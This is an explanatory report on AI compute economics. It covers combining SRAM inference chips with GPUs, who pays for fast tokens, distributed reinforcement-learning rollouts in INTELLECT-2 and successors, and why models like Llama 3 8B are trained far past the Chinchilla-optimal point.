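Nvidia proposes several ways to combine its LPX racks with Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. In the simplest, the GPUs process the prompt and send the KV cache to the LPUs, which do all the decoding. The LPUs need enough SRAM to hold both the weights and the caches, so this setup suits smaller models.

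For larger models, Nvidia also divides each decode step. The GPUs keep the KV caches in HBM and compute attention, while the LPUs store and run the feed-forward layers, which include the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The Cryptonomist (2026) calculates that these layers contain 97.7 per cent of DeepSeek R1's parameters. Unlike the caches, these layers do not grow with the number of users. But each token must travel from the GPUs to the LPUs and back in every layer. At 1,000 tokens a second, R1 would have about 16 microseconds for each of its 61 layers, including the round trip.

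For speculative decoding, a small model on the LPUs can draft tokens for a large model on the GPUs to check. Each rack keeps its own caches, and only the drafted tokens have to cross between racks.

Nvidia has published measurements of LPX only for Gemma 4 31B, which fits in a single rack. Nvidia's figures for a 2-trillion-parameter model running on LPX and Rubin racks together are projections. In the performance curves that ServeTheHome describes, adding LPUs raises the maximum speed per user up to fivefold, but total output per watt falls as the LPUs do more of the work.

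SambaNova, another maker of inference chips, has built a system with Intel, which the companies demonstrated in November 2026. Intel's D-Series GPUs handle prefill and SambaNova's SN50 handles decode (Peddie, 2026, *Intel and SambaNova split inference workloads*). The system uses standard Ethernet and air cooling, so it could fit into existing data centres, whereas LPX racks need liquid cooling. Ethernet can be fast enough because the cache crosses the network only once per request. A 10 GB cache would take about 0.2 seconds over a 400-gigabit link. Peddie says the demonstration leaves open questions about deployment costs and the economics of running agents.

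Other companies have announced similar combinations. AWS plans to pair its Trainium 3 chips with Cerebras wafers, and AMD has said it will integrate its GPU racks with Cerebras systems.

All these systems carry the risk that the balance between prefill and decode will shift, which led OpenAI to use Jalapeño for both phases. An operator with only GPUs could reassign them from one phase to the other, but could not do the same with LPUs.

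### Training on SRAM chips

Cerebras systems can train models as well as run them, while Groq built its chips for inference, as Metavert's *Cerebras vs Groq* notes. Storing weights in SRAM therefore does not by itself limit a chip to inference. OpenAI's contract with Cerebras reserves machines for serving models, although that type of machine can also train them.

SRAM's small capacity is an even greater problem in training. At 10 bytes per parameter, one wafer could hold the weights and optimiser data for a model of about 4.4 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. Training a larger model requires memory outside the wafer or many wafers working together. Stratechery doubts that the network between Cerebras chips is good enough for training and considers the chips best suited to inference.

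### Who pays for fast tokens

Some customers pay a great deal for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast, according to *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's article on Cerebras. In that article, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (2026), Xie, Nanos and Kan describe how they came to view Cerebras more favourably. Activant Capital reports that SemiAnalysis spent 80 per cent of its Claude Code budget on fast mode, which at six times the price would be about 40 per cent of its tokens. SemiAnalysis is not a typical customer, though, because its analysts are well paid.

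A fast answer is worth most when someone is waiting for it. Suppose a programmer whose time costs $100 an hour asks for a change that takes 50,000 output tokens. Raising the speed from 60 to 750 tokens a second cuts the wait from about 14 minutes to just over one, which saves about $21 of the programmer's time. Even at $45 per million tokens, a price that daily.dev mentions for LPX, the output would cost $2.25. If the programmer does other work in the meantime, or runs several agents in parallel, most of that saving disappears.

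OpenAI suggests using Ultrafast for time-sensitive work, such as diagnosing system failures, spotting suspicious transactions or helping customers by voice. It also expects that researchers will run several experiments in a day instead of one batch overnight.

Faster decoding speeds up a whole task by less than it speeds up token generation. Cerebras tested Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and found that Ultrafast finished the tasks 5.6 times as fast as the standard version. If decoding was 14 times as fast, other work, such as running tools and reading prompts, took up about two-thirds of the time on Ultrafast. Even instant decoding would then make these tasks less than nine times as fast as on the standard version.

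There is a strong case for serving most requests on GPUs. When OpenAI introduced Codex-Spark, it said GPUs still gave "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage". ServeTheHome reports that GPUs remain the most efficient choice when total output matters and users can wait. Ordinary serving is also getting cheaper. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by 80 per cent and credited efficiency improvements (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Such cuts make it harder to justify paying extra for speed when nobody is waiting for the result.

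Some customers may choose SRAM chips for reasons other than speed. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told analysts that long waits and rising prices for GPUs were creating an opportunity for his company. That opportunity could shrink if GPUs become easier to buy.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, sees fast tokens as a substantial but minority market. According to 财联社, he would give Groq chips about a quarter of the data-centre space devoted to coding and fill the rest of his data centres with Vera Rubin systems. Groq's share across all AI services would be smaller, because coding is one of the uses where speed is most valuable.

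## Reinforcement learning split across machines in INTELLECT-2

Inference hardware can also help train models, because much of reinforcement learning consists of inference. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the company Prime Intellect had outside contributors around the world run the inference on their own machines while a separate cluster did the training. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) calls INTELLECT-2 the first model of its size trained through globally distributed reinforcement learning.

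### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, known as rollouts, rather than from existing text as in pretraining. The model generates several rollouts for each task, and a program scores them, for example by comparing an answer with the known solution or running tests on code. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the tokens of better rollouts become more likely and those of worse ones less likely. It then sends the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

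INTELLECT-2 used a common method called GRPO, which compares the rollouts for one task with each other. In the simplest form of GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. If 4 of 16 rollouts solve a problem and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct rollout then has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The sign and size of the advantage determine the direction and strength of the adjustment to the model. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

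Only the step that adjusts the model's weights needs gradients and an optimiser. Generating rollouts is ordinary prefill and decode, and each machine can work on its own tasks without contacting the others.

### How INTELLECT-2 divided the work

Prime Intellect trained QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, on 285,000 maths and coding tasks. According to the project's announcement, *INTELLECT-2*, a machine with four RTX 3090 consumer GPUs was enough to contribute. Those GPUs have 96 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the model's 62 GB of weights. Training the model at 10 bytes per parameter would take 320 GB, so the same machine could not have trained it alone.

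In each round, the contributors generated 16 rollouts for each of 256 tasks, and the trainer used these 4,096 rollouts to update the weights eight times. If the contributors and the trainer took turns, each would be idle while the other worked. INTELLECT-2 was asynchronous, so the contributors kept generating rollouts with older weights, normally from two rounds before. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report first testing this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its rewards rose as they did in synchronous training, even with weights four rounds old.

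The trainer distributed new weights through relay servers, which began forwarding the file before they had received all of it. Sending the weights to all the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second. In the main run, collecting enough checked rollouts for a round took another 29 minutes. The total of 43 minutes is about the length of two 21-minute training rounds, so a delay of two rounds kept the trainer busy almost all the time.

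Anyone could join, so a contributor might have cheated by running a smaller model. To detect this, the generating software recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens, which slowed generation by about 1 per cent. A trusted machine then ran the finished text through the real model and compared the fingerprints. Checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating because the trusted machine could process all the tokens together, as in prefill. Other checks caught contributors who cut answers short or picked easy tasks. If a file failed any check, the system rejected it and removed the contributor.

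Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference used about 4.5 times as much computing as training. Training takes three times as many operations per token, so if the figure counts operations performed, the contributors generated more than 13 tokens for every token used in training. Some of the extra tokens would have been in groups with identical scores, which the system discarded. If the figure instead counts the operations the machines could have performed, part of the gap comes from arithmetic units that sat idle during decode.

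The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. It fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. The run also aimed to teach the model to keep its reasoning to a requested length, but the model didn't learn this. Prime Intellect attributes the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already undergone. The run is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can be split across machines than that doing so produces a much stronger model.

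### INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2

For its next model, Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 H200 GPUs with a fast network, but kept generation and training on separate machines. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Sixteen nodes of eight GPUs each trained the model, and another 44 nodes generated rollouts. The generating nodes switched to new weights in the middle of an answer, so one rollout could contain text from several versions of the model. A step took about 25 minutes with these switches and more than twice as long without them.

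INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 84.6 for GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai built from the same base model. Part of that lead may come from an earlier stage of training INTELLECT-3 on worked examples.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, again used distant machines to train Composer 2, a trillion-parameter model based on Kimi K2.5. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Fireworks AI, an inference provider, generated rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe that needed no direct link to the training cluster. Reinforcement learning changes the weights only slightly at each step, so Cursor sent just the compressed differences, which came to a few gigabytes. At INTELLECT-2's transfer speed, a full set of 8-bit weights would take nearly four hours to send, while 5 GB would take just over a minute.

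### How much of the work is generation

Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning can take more computing than pretraining. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining on 6,144 GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 GPUs for around four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. If all of those GPUs ran throughout, this stage took 7.1 million GPU-hours. There were 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs generating rollouts for each GPU that trained the model, so generation would have taken 5.6 to 6 million GPU-hours, more than half the total for both stages.

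The split varies widely between projects. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2025) reports a run on more than 3,000 GPUs at Alibaba, with five GPUs generating for every one training. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) covers a software-engineering agent, and *Maco-RL* (2026) covers an agent for mixed tasks. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and *SCALECUA* (2026) are about agents that operate a computer through its screen.

| Run | Chips training | Chips generating | Share generating |
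|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Alibaba run | 1 part | 5 parts | 83% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 1 part | 3.9 to 5.4 parts | 80–84% |
| *FlashNext-RL* | 8 | 24 | 75% |
| Senghaas and colleagues, INTELLECT-3 | 128 | 352 | 73% |
| *Qwen-CUA* | 256 | 256 | 50% |
| *Maco-RL* | 64 | 32, later 40 | 33–38% |
| *SCALECUA* | 48 | 16 | 25% |

SCALECUA's low share is partly because it cuts each rollout into segments for training, and smaller segments mean more work for the trainer.

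Measurements of generation's share of training time also vary. *DORA* (2026) puts it at 50 to 80 per cent of a training step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier results from about 70 to over 90 per cent, but reports 49 per cent in its own tests, or 58 per cent with longer reasoning.

Long tasks raise generation's share of the time because a generator must write one token after another, while the trainer can process the whole text at once. In *Libra*'s (2026) tests, lengthening the text from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens increased generation time from 30 to 2,850 seconds, but training time only from 135 to 527 seconds. If the two phases run one after the other, generation's share rises from 18 to 84 per cent. A few very long rollouts also delay the rest. With a coding agent, the longest tenth of rollouts took over half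 of the total generation time.

Agents also have to wait for their tools. When Gao and colleagues trained a small coding agent, generation took 54 per cent of each step, training took 23 per cent and starting the software environments took 15 per cent. Faster inference chips would not shorten the time spent starting those environments.

### Cheaper chips for generating

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a chip that is poor at training can be good at generating. Nvidia's H20 has 15 per cent of the H800's arithmetic speed but 19 per cent more memory bandwidth, and costs about a third as much. They compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost roughly the same. On maths problems with long reasoning, the H20s took 49 to 79 per cent as long as the H800s. On a game with many short turns, the H800s were faster, taking as little as 53 per cent as long as the H20s, because the model had to read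 a growing history at every turn, so prefill dominated the workload.

Using both types of chip for generation worked best. With the same 32 H800s for training and about the same spending on generation, steps were 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as with generation on H800s alone. The gain depended on sending each task to the type of chip that suited it.

### Rollouts from old weights

Asynchronous training works less well when the generators fall too far behind. The update is designed for rollouts written by the current model, and old ones may contain mistakes it no longer makes. Many trainers correct for this by weighting each token by the ratio of the probability the current model gives it to the probability the generator gave it. If the ratio is 2, the current model is twice as likely to choose the token, so the token counts twice as much. INTELLECT-3's trainer ignores tokens with a ratio below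 0.5 or above 5.

Developers also limit the age of rollouts, but some are stricter than others. *Motif 3* (2026) allows a delay of one update, and Qwen-CUA allows four. INTELLECT-3 discards a rollout if more than eight versions of the model contributed to it. INTELLECT-2's two rounds amount to about 16 updates.

INTELLECT-2's test of older weights used a small model and texts of only 2,048 tokens, so it is weak evidence about long agent tasks. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the drift can be far larger when the weights change several times during one rollout. Gao and colleagues found that looser limits on delay made steps at most 1.22 times as fast. Allowing a delay of two versions instead of one sped up learning at first but slowed it later, so they chose one. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) adds that some methods tolerate little delay, such as distillation, in which a model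 learns from another model's judgement of its output.

### Numerical mismatch

The generator and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities even when their weights are identical. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result, and inference software uses a different order from training software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the mismatch is worse for mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny difference can lead the router to pick another expert.

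*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by training a 30-billion-parameter model twice. One run used the standard inference program vLLM, and the other used a program whose results matched the trainer's exactly. The average reward reached 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM, but rose to 0.753 with exact matching.

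Exact matching slows generation, so most developers reduce the mismatch or correct for it. Cursor recorded which experts the generator chose and made the trainer use nearly all the same ones. It also ran the trainer's forward pass with 4-bit numbers to match the generators. Developers have a strong incentive to use such low-precision numbers. Cognition, a coding company, reports in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that using them made generation two to three times as fast, but only after it changed its training method to cope with the mismatch.

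*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that rounding alone does not explain the instability. Its experiments kept training stable by lowering the learning rate, the size of each update, when answers suddenly became longer. This approach would make the problem easier to manage on unfamiliar hardware. Still, a chip such as Jalapeño or Groq's LPU does arithmetic differently from a GPU and could widen the mismatch, so its owner would need to test it before using it for rollouts.

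### Why pretraining stays in one cluster

Slow links are tolerable for rollouts because a slightly outdated model can still produce correct solutions that are useful for training. They would stall ordinary pretraining, where every update needs the gradients from all the chips. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, sending 140 GB of gradients at INTELLECT-2's 590 megabits a second would add about half an hour to each of the 940,000 steps, extending the run from 17 days to more than 50 years.

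Jaghouar and colleagues say that some methods can cut communication in pretraining up to a hundredfold by exchanging data much less often, but that communication becomes the limit again as models grow.

### Counting inference chips

Adding inference chips can speed up training only while the trainer is waiting for rollouts. In Alibaba's large run, the training GPUs spent up to 62 per cent of a step waiting, and Gao and colleagues estimate that removing the delays would have cut training time by 22 per cent.

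A count of a company's inference chips can therefore overstate its capacity to serve users. Suppose a company has 100,000 inference chips and uses 10,000 other chips to train by reinforcement learning. If each training chip needs 4.5 inference chips to generate its rollouts, 45,000 of the inference chips are used for training and 55,000 serve users. Counting all 100,000 would overstate serving capacity by more than 80 per cent. Counts of Google's TPU 8i have the same problem, because Google recommends the chip for both serving and reinforcement learning.

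The division can also change from hour to hour. *ROSE* (2026) proposes generating rollouts on GPUs that serve users, which would suit the quiet hours when DeepSeek moves machines to research. A chip in a training cluster may also spend much of its time on inference. In the system *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes, generation and training take turns on the same chips, so nobody has to decide in advance how many to reserve for each.

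## Why Llama 3 8B was trained far past the cheapest point

A developer can also make serving cheaper before choosing hardware, by training a smaller model. Halving the parameters halves the arithmetic for each served token, and a smaller model can match a larger one if it learns from more text. The developer pays for the extra training once but saves computing on every token served.

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Meta (2024) reported training it on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The best-known rule for using training compute efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter.

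### The Chinchilla rule

The rule comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the combination of model size and data that gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that a developer who doubles the parameters should also double the tokens. Until then, developers had enlarged their models but kept the amount of data roughly the same.

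To test the rule, the team trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with as much compute as DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the guidance and found that it holds up.

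The rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, but doesn't account for how much people will use the model. Meta put the optimal amount of data for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, but trained Llama 3 8B on 75 times as much, and the model was still improving at the end. Meta acknowledged that a larger model could have matched its performance with less training compute, but said developers generally prefer smaller models because they are much more efficient to run.

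According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's largest Llama 3 model, unlike the 8B model, was close to the most efficient size for its compute budget. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The 8B model took about 7.2 × 10²³, only 2 per cent as many, so training it inefficiently added little to Meta's total compute use.

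Other developers have since trained small models on even more tokens per parameter. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens. The newsletter Interconnects reports that Liquid AI extended the training of its 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, and that in informal tests it came very close to a Qwen3 model over three times its size. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) covers mixture-of-experts models, which have two ratios of tokens to parameters, one counting all parameters and one counting only the active parameters used for each token.

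| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 3 flagship | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.2 billion | 28 trillion | 23,000 | 23,000 |
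| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion (13 billion) | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion (1 billion) | 10 trillion | 1,700 | 10,000 |

### What a model costs over its lifetime

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added serving to the calculation. For a model with N parameters that learns from D tokens and then serves T tokens, counting both prompts and answers:

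lifetime operations = 6ND + 2NT

Hoffmann and colleagues looked for the best quality from a fixed amount of training compute, while Sardana and colleagues looked for the N and D that reach a given quality with the fewest lifetime operations. When a model serves far fewer tokens than it was trained on, the Chinchilla rule still gives nearly the right answer. As T grows, the best model becomes smaller and its training longer. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model while serving 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommended 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training data, which would save 28 per cent of all operations.

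This advice works only if small models keep learning from so much data. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The models kept improving throughout, though only the smallest went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. Each further improvement required much more data than the one before.

### When a smaller model pays for itself

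Working out the trade requires a formula for quality. Hoffmann and colleagues used a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the team's published coefficients fitted them poorly. The team had rounded the coefficients too coarsely, and its fitting program had stopped too early. The original coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's own rule. The corrected formula implies about 20:

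loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second and third terms are 0.0815 and 0.0752. Halving the parameters raises the second term to 0.1037. To keep the loss the same, the third must fall to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion tokens.

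| | 70 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.65 trillion |
| Operations in training | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Operations per served token | 140 billion | 70 billion |
| Lifetime total, 1 trillion tokens served | 7.3 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Lifetime total, 10 trillion tokens served | 19.9 × 10²³ | 14.7 × 10²³ |

The smaller model takes 1.8 × 10²³ more operations to train but uses 70 billion fewer for each token served. After about 2.5 trillion served tokens, the two models have used the same total number of operations, and from then on the smaller model's total is lower.

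Shrinking the model further soon takes far more training compute. A model with 17.5 billion parameters would need about 29 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and training it would take four times as much compute as training the 35-billion-parameter model. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of data would be enough to reach that loss.

By the same formula, Llama 3 8B is about as good as a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens. Llama 3 8B took 5.5 times as much compute to train, but because it is smaller, it uses less compute per served token, and the savings make up the difference after about 11 trillion tokens. With the same training compute, Meta could have built a better model by training 81 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, but serving each token would have taken ten times as much compute.

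These results depend heavily on the coefficients. Sardana and colleagues used the original ones, but with the corrected formula, their switch from 30 billion to 13.6 billion parameters would save about 41 per cent instead of 28. They also found that formulas fitted to ordinary training runs overestimate the benefit of very long runs. With the coefficients they fitted to all their own runs, the 35-billion-parameter model would need about 6 trillion training tokens, and would have to serve nearly 10 trillion tokens before the savings offset the extra training. But those coefficients come from models of at most 6 billion parameters, and the published values are rounded.

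Applying the Chinchilla formula to Llama 3 8B requires even more extrapolation, because the model was trained on 30 times as much data as any model in the original experiments. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. On one full set of training runs, the new formula had less than half the Chinchilla formula's error in predicting the results of training on larger data sets, although the two formulas' errors were nearly equal on the most distant predictions.

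### How cheaper inference hardware changes the choice

The lifetime formula counts operations, but companies pay for time on chips. In the earlier single-chip example, a decode operation cost about three times as much as a training operation. At those prices, the 35-billion-parameter model breaks even after about 0.85 trillion output tokens instead of 2.5 trillion.

Sardana and colleagues assumed a much larger gap, with chips using 50 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed in training but only 1 per cent when generating text. For 2 trillion served tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model needed only 1.3 per cent more operations than the minimum, but it cost 36 per cent more than the cheapest model. Large services have since narrowed the gap. DeepSeek's figures for 2025 imply that a decode operation cost about 2.5 times as much as a training operation, rather than the 50 times assumed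 in the paper. A provider with few users and small batches may still be closer to the older assumption.

Inference-only hardware further narrows the gap in serving cost between small and large models, which weakens the case for a smaller one. If a new chip halves the cost of output, the smaller 35-billion-parameter model saves half as much money per token and must serve 1.7 trillion output tokens to recover its extra training cost. Developers can then afford to serve larger models. However, if lower prices lead customers to use twice as many tokens, the smaller model recovers that cost as quickly as before.

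### The argument for an equal split

In 2024 Ege Erdil used the same trade to argue, in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, that a developer should use similar amounts of compute for training a model and serving it. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training compute lets it serve equally good answers with a tenth of the inference compute, it can use 10 units for each, and the total falls from 101 to 20.

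A formula with two inputs shows where the equal split comes from. Let X be the compute for training and Y the compute for inference, and suppose the quality of the service depends on:

Xᵃ × Yᵇ

If the developer increases X by 1 per cent, Y can fall by a/b per cent without changing the quality. This adds 1 per cent of X to the total and removes a/b per cent of Y, so more training reduces the total as long as the amount removed is larger than the amount added. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which gives X/Y = a/b and makes training's share of the total a/(a + b).

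The split is equal only if a = b, meaning that ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute to exactly a tenth. If it cut inference to a hundredth, training should get two-thirds of the compute. Erdil based the one-for-one trade on Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier review of several techniques. They estimated that cutting either training or inference compute tenfold takes somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other, which Erdil simplified to exactly tenfold. His conclusion doesn't need a and b to be equal, because the best amounts of training and inference compute stay within a factor of ten of each other as long as a and b do.

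At the Chinchilla point, making a model slightly smaller without lowering its quality takes almost no extra training compute. Once a model has been trained on far more data, each further reduction takes much more. With the corrected loss formula, the best share of total compute for training is 0.3658 times the data term, divided by 0.3478 times the size term. The next table shows the amount of use at which each model takes the least total compute for its quality.

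| Model | Extra training for 1% less inference | Best training share | Served tokens that justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.03% | 97% | 0.1 trillion |
| 35 billion parameters, 3.65 trillion tokens | 0.9% | 54% | 9 trillion |
| Llama 3 8B, 15 trillion tokens | 4.2% | 19% | 190 trillion |

The 35-billion-parameter model comes close to an equal split of compute between training and inference, while Llama 3 8B is far from it. A developer dividing compute equally would have reached Llama 3 8B's quality with about 15 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. By this measure, Meta trained too small a model for too long, unless it expected enormous use.

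Meta may have had reasons that the formula leaves out. It published the model's weights, so other companies and individuals pay for much of the serving, and the total number of tokens served is unknown. At 16 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB and fits on one good consumer graphics card, but a 34-billion-parameter model takes up 68 GB, which is too much for one card. Meta also needed about as much data for its flagship model. Smaller models also answer faster, and Sardana and colleagues note that this could attract more users than a larger model of the same quality.

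### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, which increases the number of tokens served and favours a smaller model. But the lifetime formula assumes that two equally good models serve the same number of tokens. A small model may need to reason for longer or try several times to solve the same problem, which would reduce the saving.

In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added repeated attempts at a question to the Chinchilla formula. They gave every model the same inference budget and counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. With their budget of 2 billion operations per token, a model with 37 million parameters could make 27 attempts, while a model with 901 million could make only one.

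The best choice was a much smaller model with much more training than Chinchilla recommends. To test this prediction, the researchers trained 21 such models and compared them with models that followed the Chinchilla rule and used the same training compute. The small models did better on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model answered 49.9 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million parameters, answered 27.3 per cent. The small models kept their advantage after further training on specific tasks, although the ideal model was then somewhat closer to Chinchilla's recommendation.

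All these models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones. The scoring method also assumes there is a way to recognise the correct attempt. Tests can often do this for a program, but nothing comparable exists for legal advice or an essay.

Epoch AI's *train once deploy many ai and increasing returns* lists techniques that shift compute between training and inference. Training on more data and learning from a stronger model reduce the compute needed for inference, while longer reasoning and repeated attempts reduce the training needed for a given performance. A developer that can do both has more ways to approach the cheapest split. Erdil warned that the argument fails if inference still dominates after a developer has used every way of reducing it.

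Reinforcement learning gives developers another reason to keep models small, because they must generate rollouts before serving any customers. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving should each take about a third of the compute. He called this a heuristic and also accepted a split of half for serving and a quarter each for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

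Pope then estimated how far leading companies exceed the Chinchilla rule. He assumed that one model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens, which was close to a rumoured 150 trillion training tokens. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the rule gives only 2 trillion training tokens, so he concluded that companies use about 100 times as much data. His inputs were guesses and a rumour, and doubling the active parameters would halve the ratio. Such a ratio is at least possible, since Llama 3 8B was trained on 75 to 94 times the recommended amount.

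### Distillation and mixture-of-experts models

The loss formula describes models that learn only from ordinary text, not those trained by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says distillation let Alibaba make its small models at much lower cost and effort. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Mistral derived its Ministral 3 models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, from a 24-billion-parameter model by repeatedly removing parts of it and then training the smaller version to imitate the larger.

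Distillation can therefore produce a good small model with less training than the formula predicts. Training the larger teacher model also takes compute, but a company that sells a flagship model has already trained one. Meta used its Llama 3 flagship to improve the smaller models in the later stages of training. But a bigger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters produced a better student than one with 8 billion in a test with 300 billion training tokens.

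Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to make tokens cheaper. For these models, N in the lifetime formula counts only the active parameters, but the inactive ones also improve quality. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted a loss formula that includes sparsity, which is higher when a model uses a smaller fraction of its parameters for each token. At every training budget, greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss, and the best model had more total parameters but fewer active ones. A developer can therefore reduce the arithmetic per token without the extra training that a small dense model needs.

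This saving requires more memory. Trinity Large does only about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3 8B, but its weights take up 50 times as much memory. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) finds that loss falls mainly with the total number of parameters. It recommends using as many as memory allows, then activating as many experts per token as the inference budget permits. A company like DeepSeek can spread the weights over more than a hundred GPUs. For someone with a single graphics card or a phone, a small dense model with very long training is often the better choice. This is probably why the smallest models have the highest ratios in the first table.

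The Chinchilla ratio is also less meaningful for these models, because it depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 looks close to the efficient point at 22 training tokens per total parameter, but far past it at 400 per active parameter. *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) compares open models by total parameters, while Pope used active ones.

### Short lifetimes and uncertain demand

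A smaller model must save enough compute in serving to make up for its extra training before a newer model replaces it. On the day in 2025 for which it published figures, DeepSeek's service processed 434 billion tokens, excluding prompt tokens reused from its cache. At that rate, the 35-billion-parameter model in the example would make up for its extra training in 6 days and Llama 3 8B in 26, both well within Pope's two months. With a hundredth of the traffic, the 35-billion-parameter model would need about 19 months, so the developer should probably train the larger model instead. Even at DeepSeek's rate, it would take more than a year to serve the 190 trillion tokens that would make Llama 3 8B the choice with the lowest total compute.

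Developers also have to choose a model's size before they know the demand for it. Pope suggests discounting the expected number of tokens by the chance that the model disappoints and the company never releases it. If that chance is 50%, the 35-billion-parameter model would have to serve 5 trillion tokens if it succeeded, instead of 2.5 trillion, to justify the extra training.

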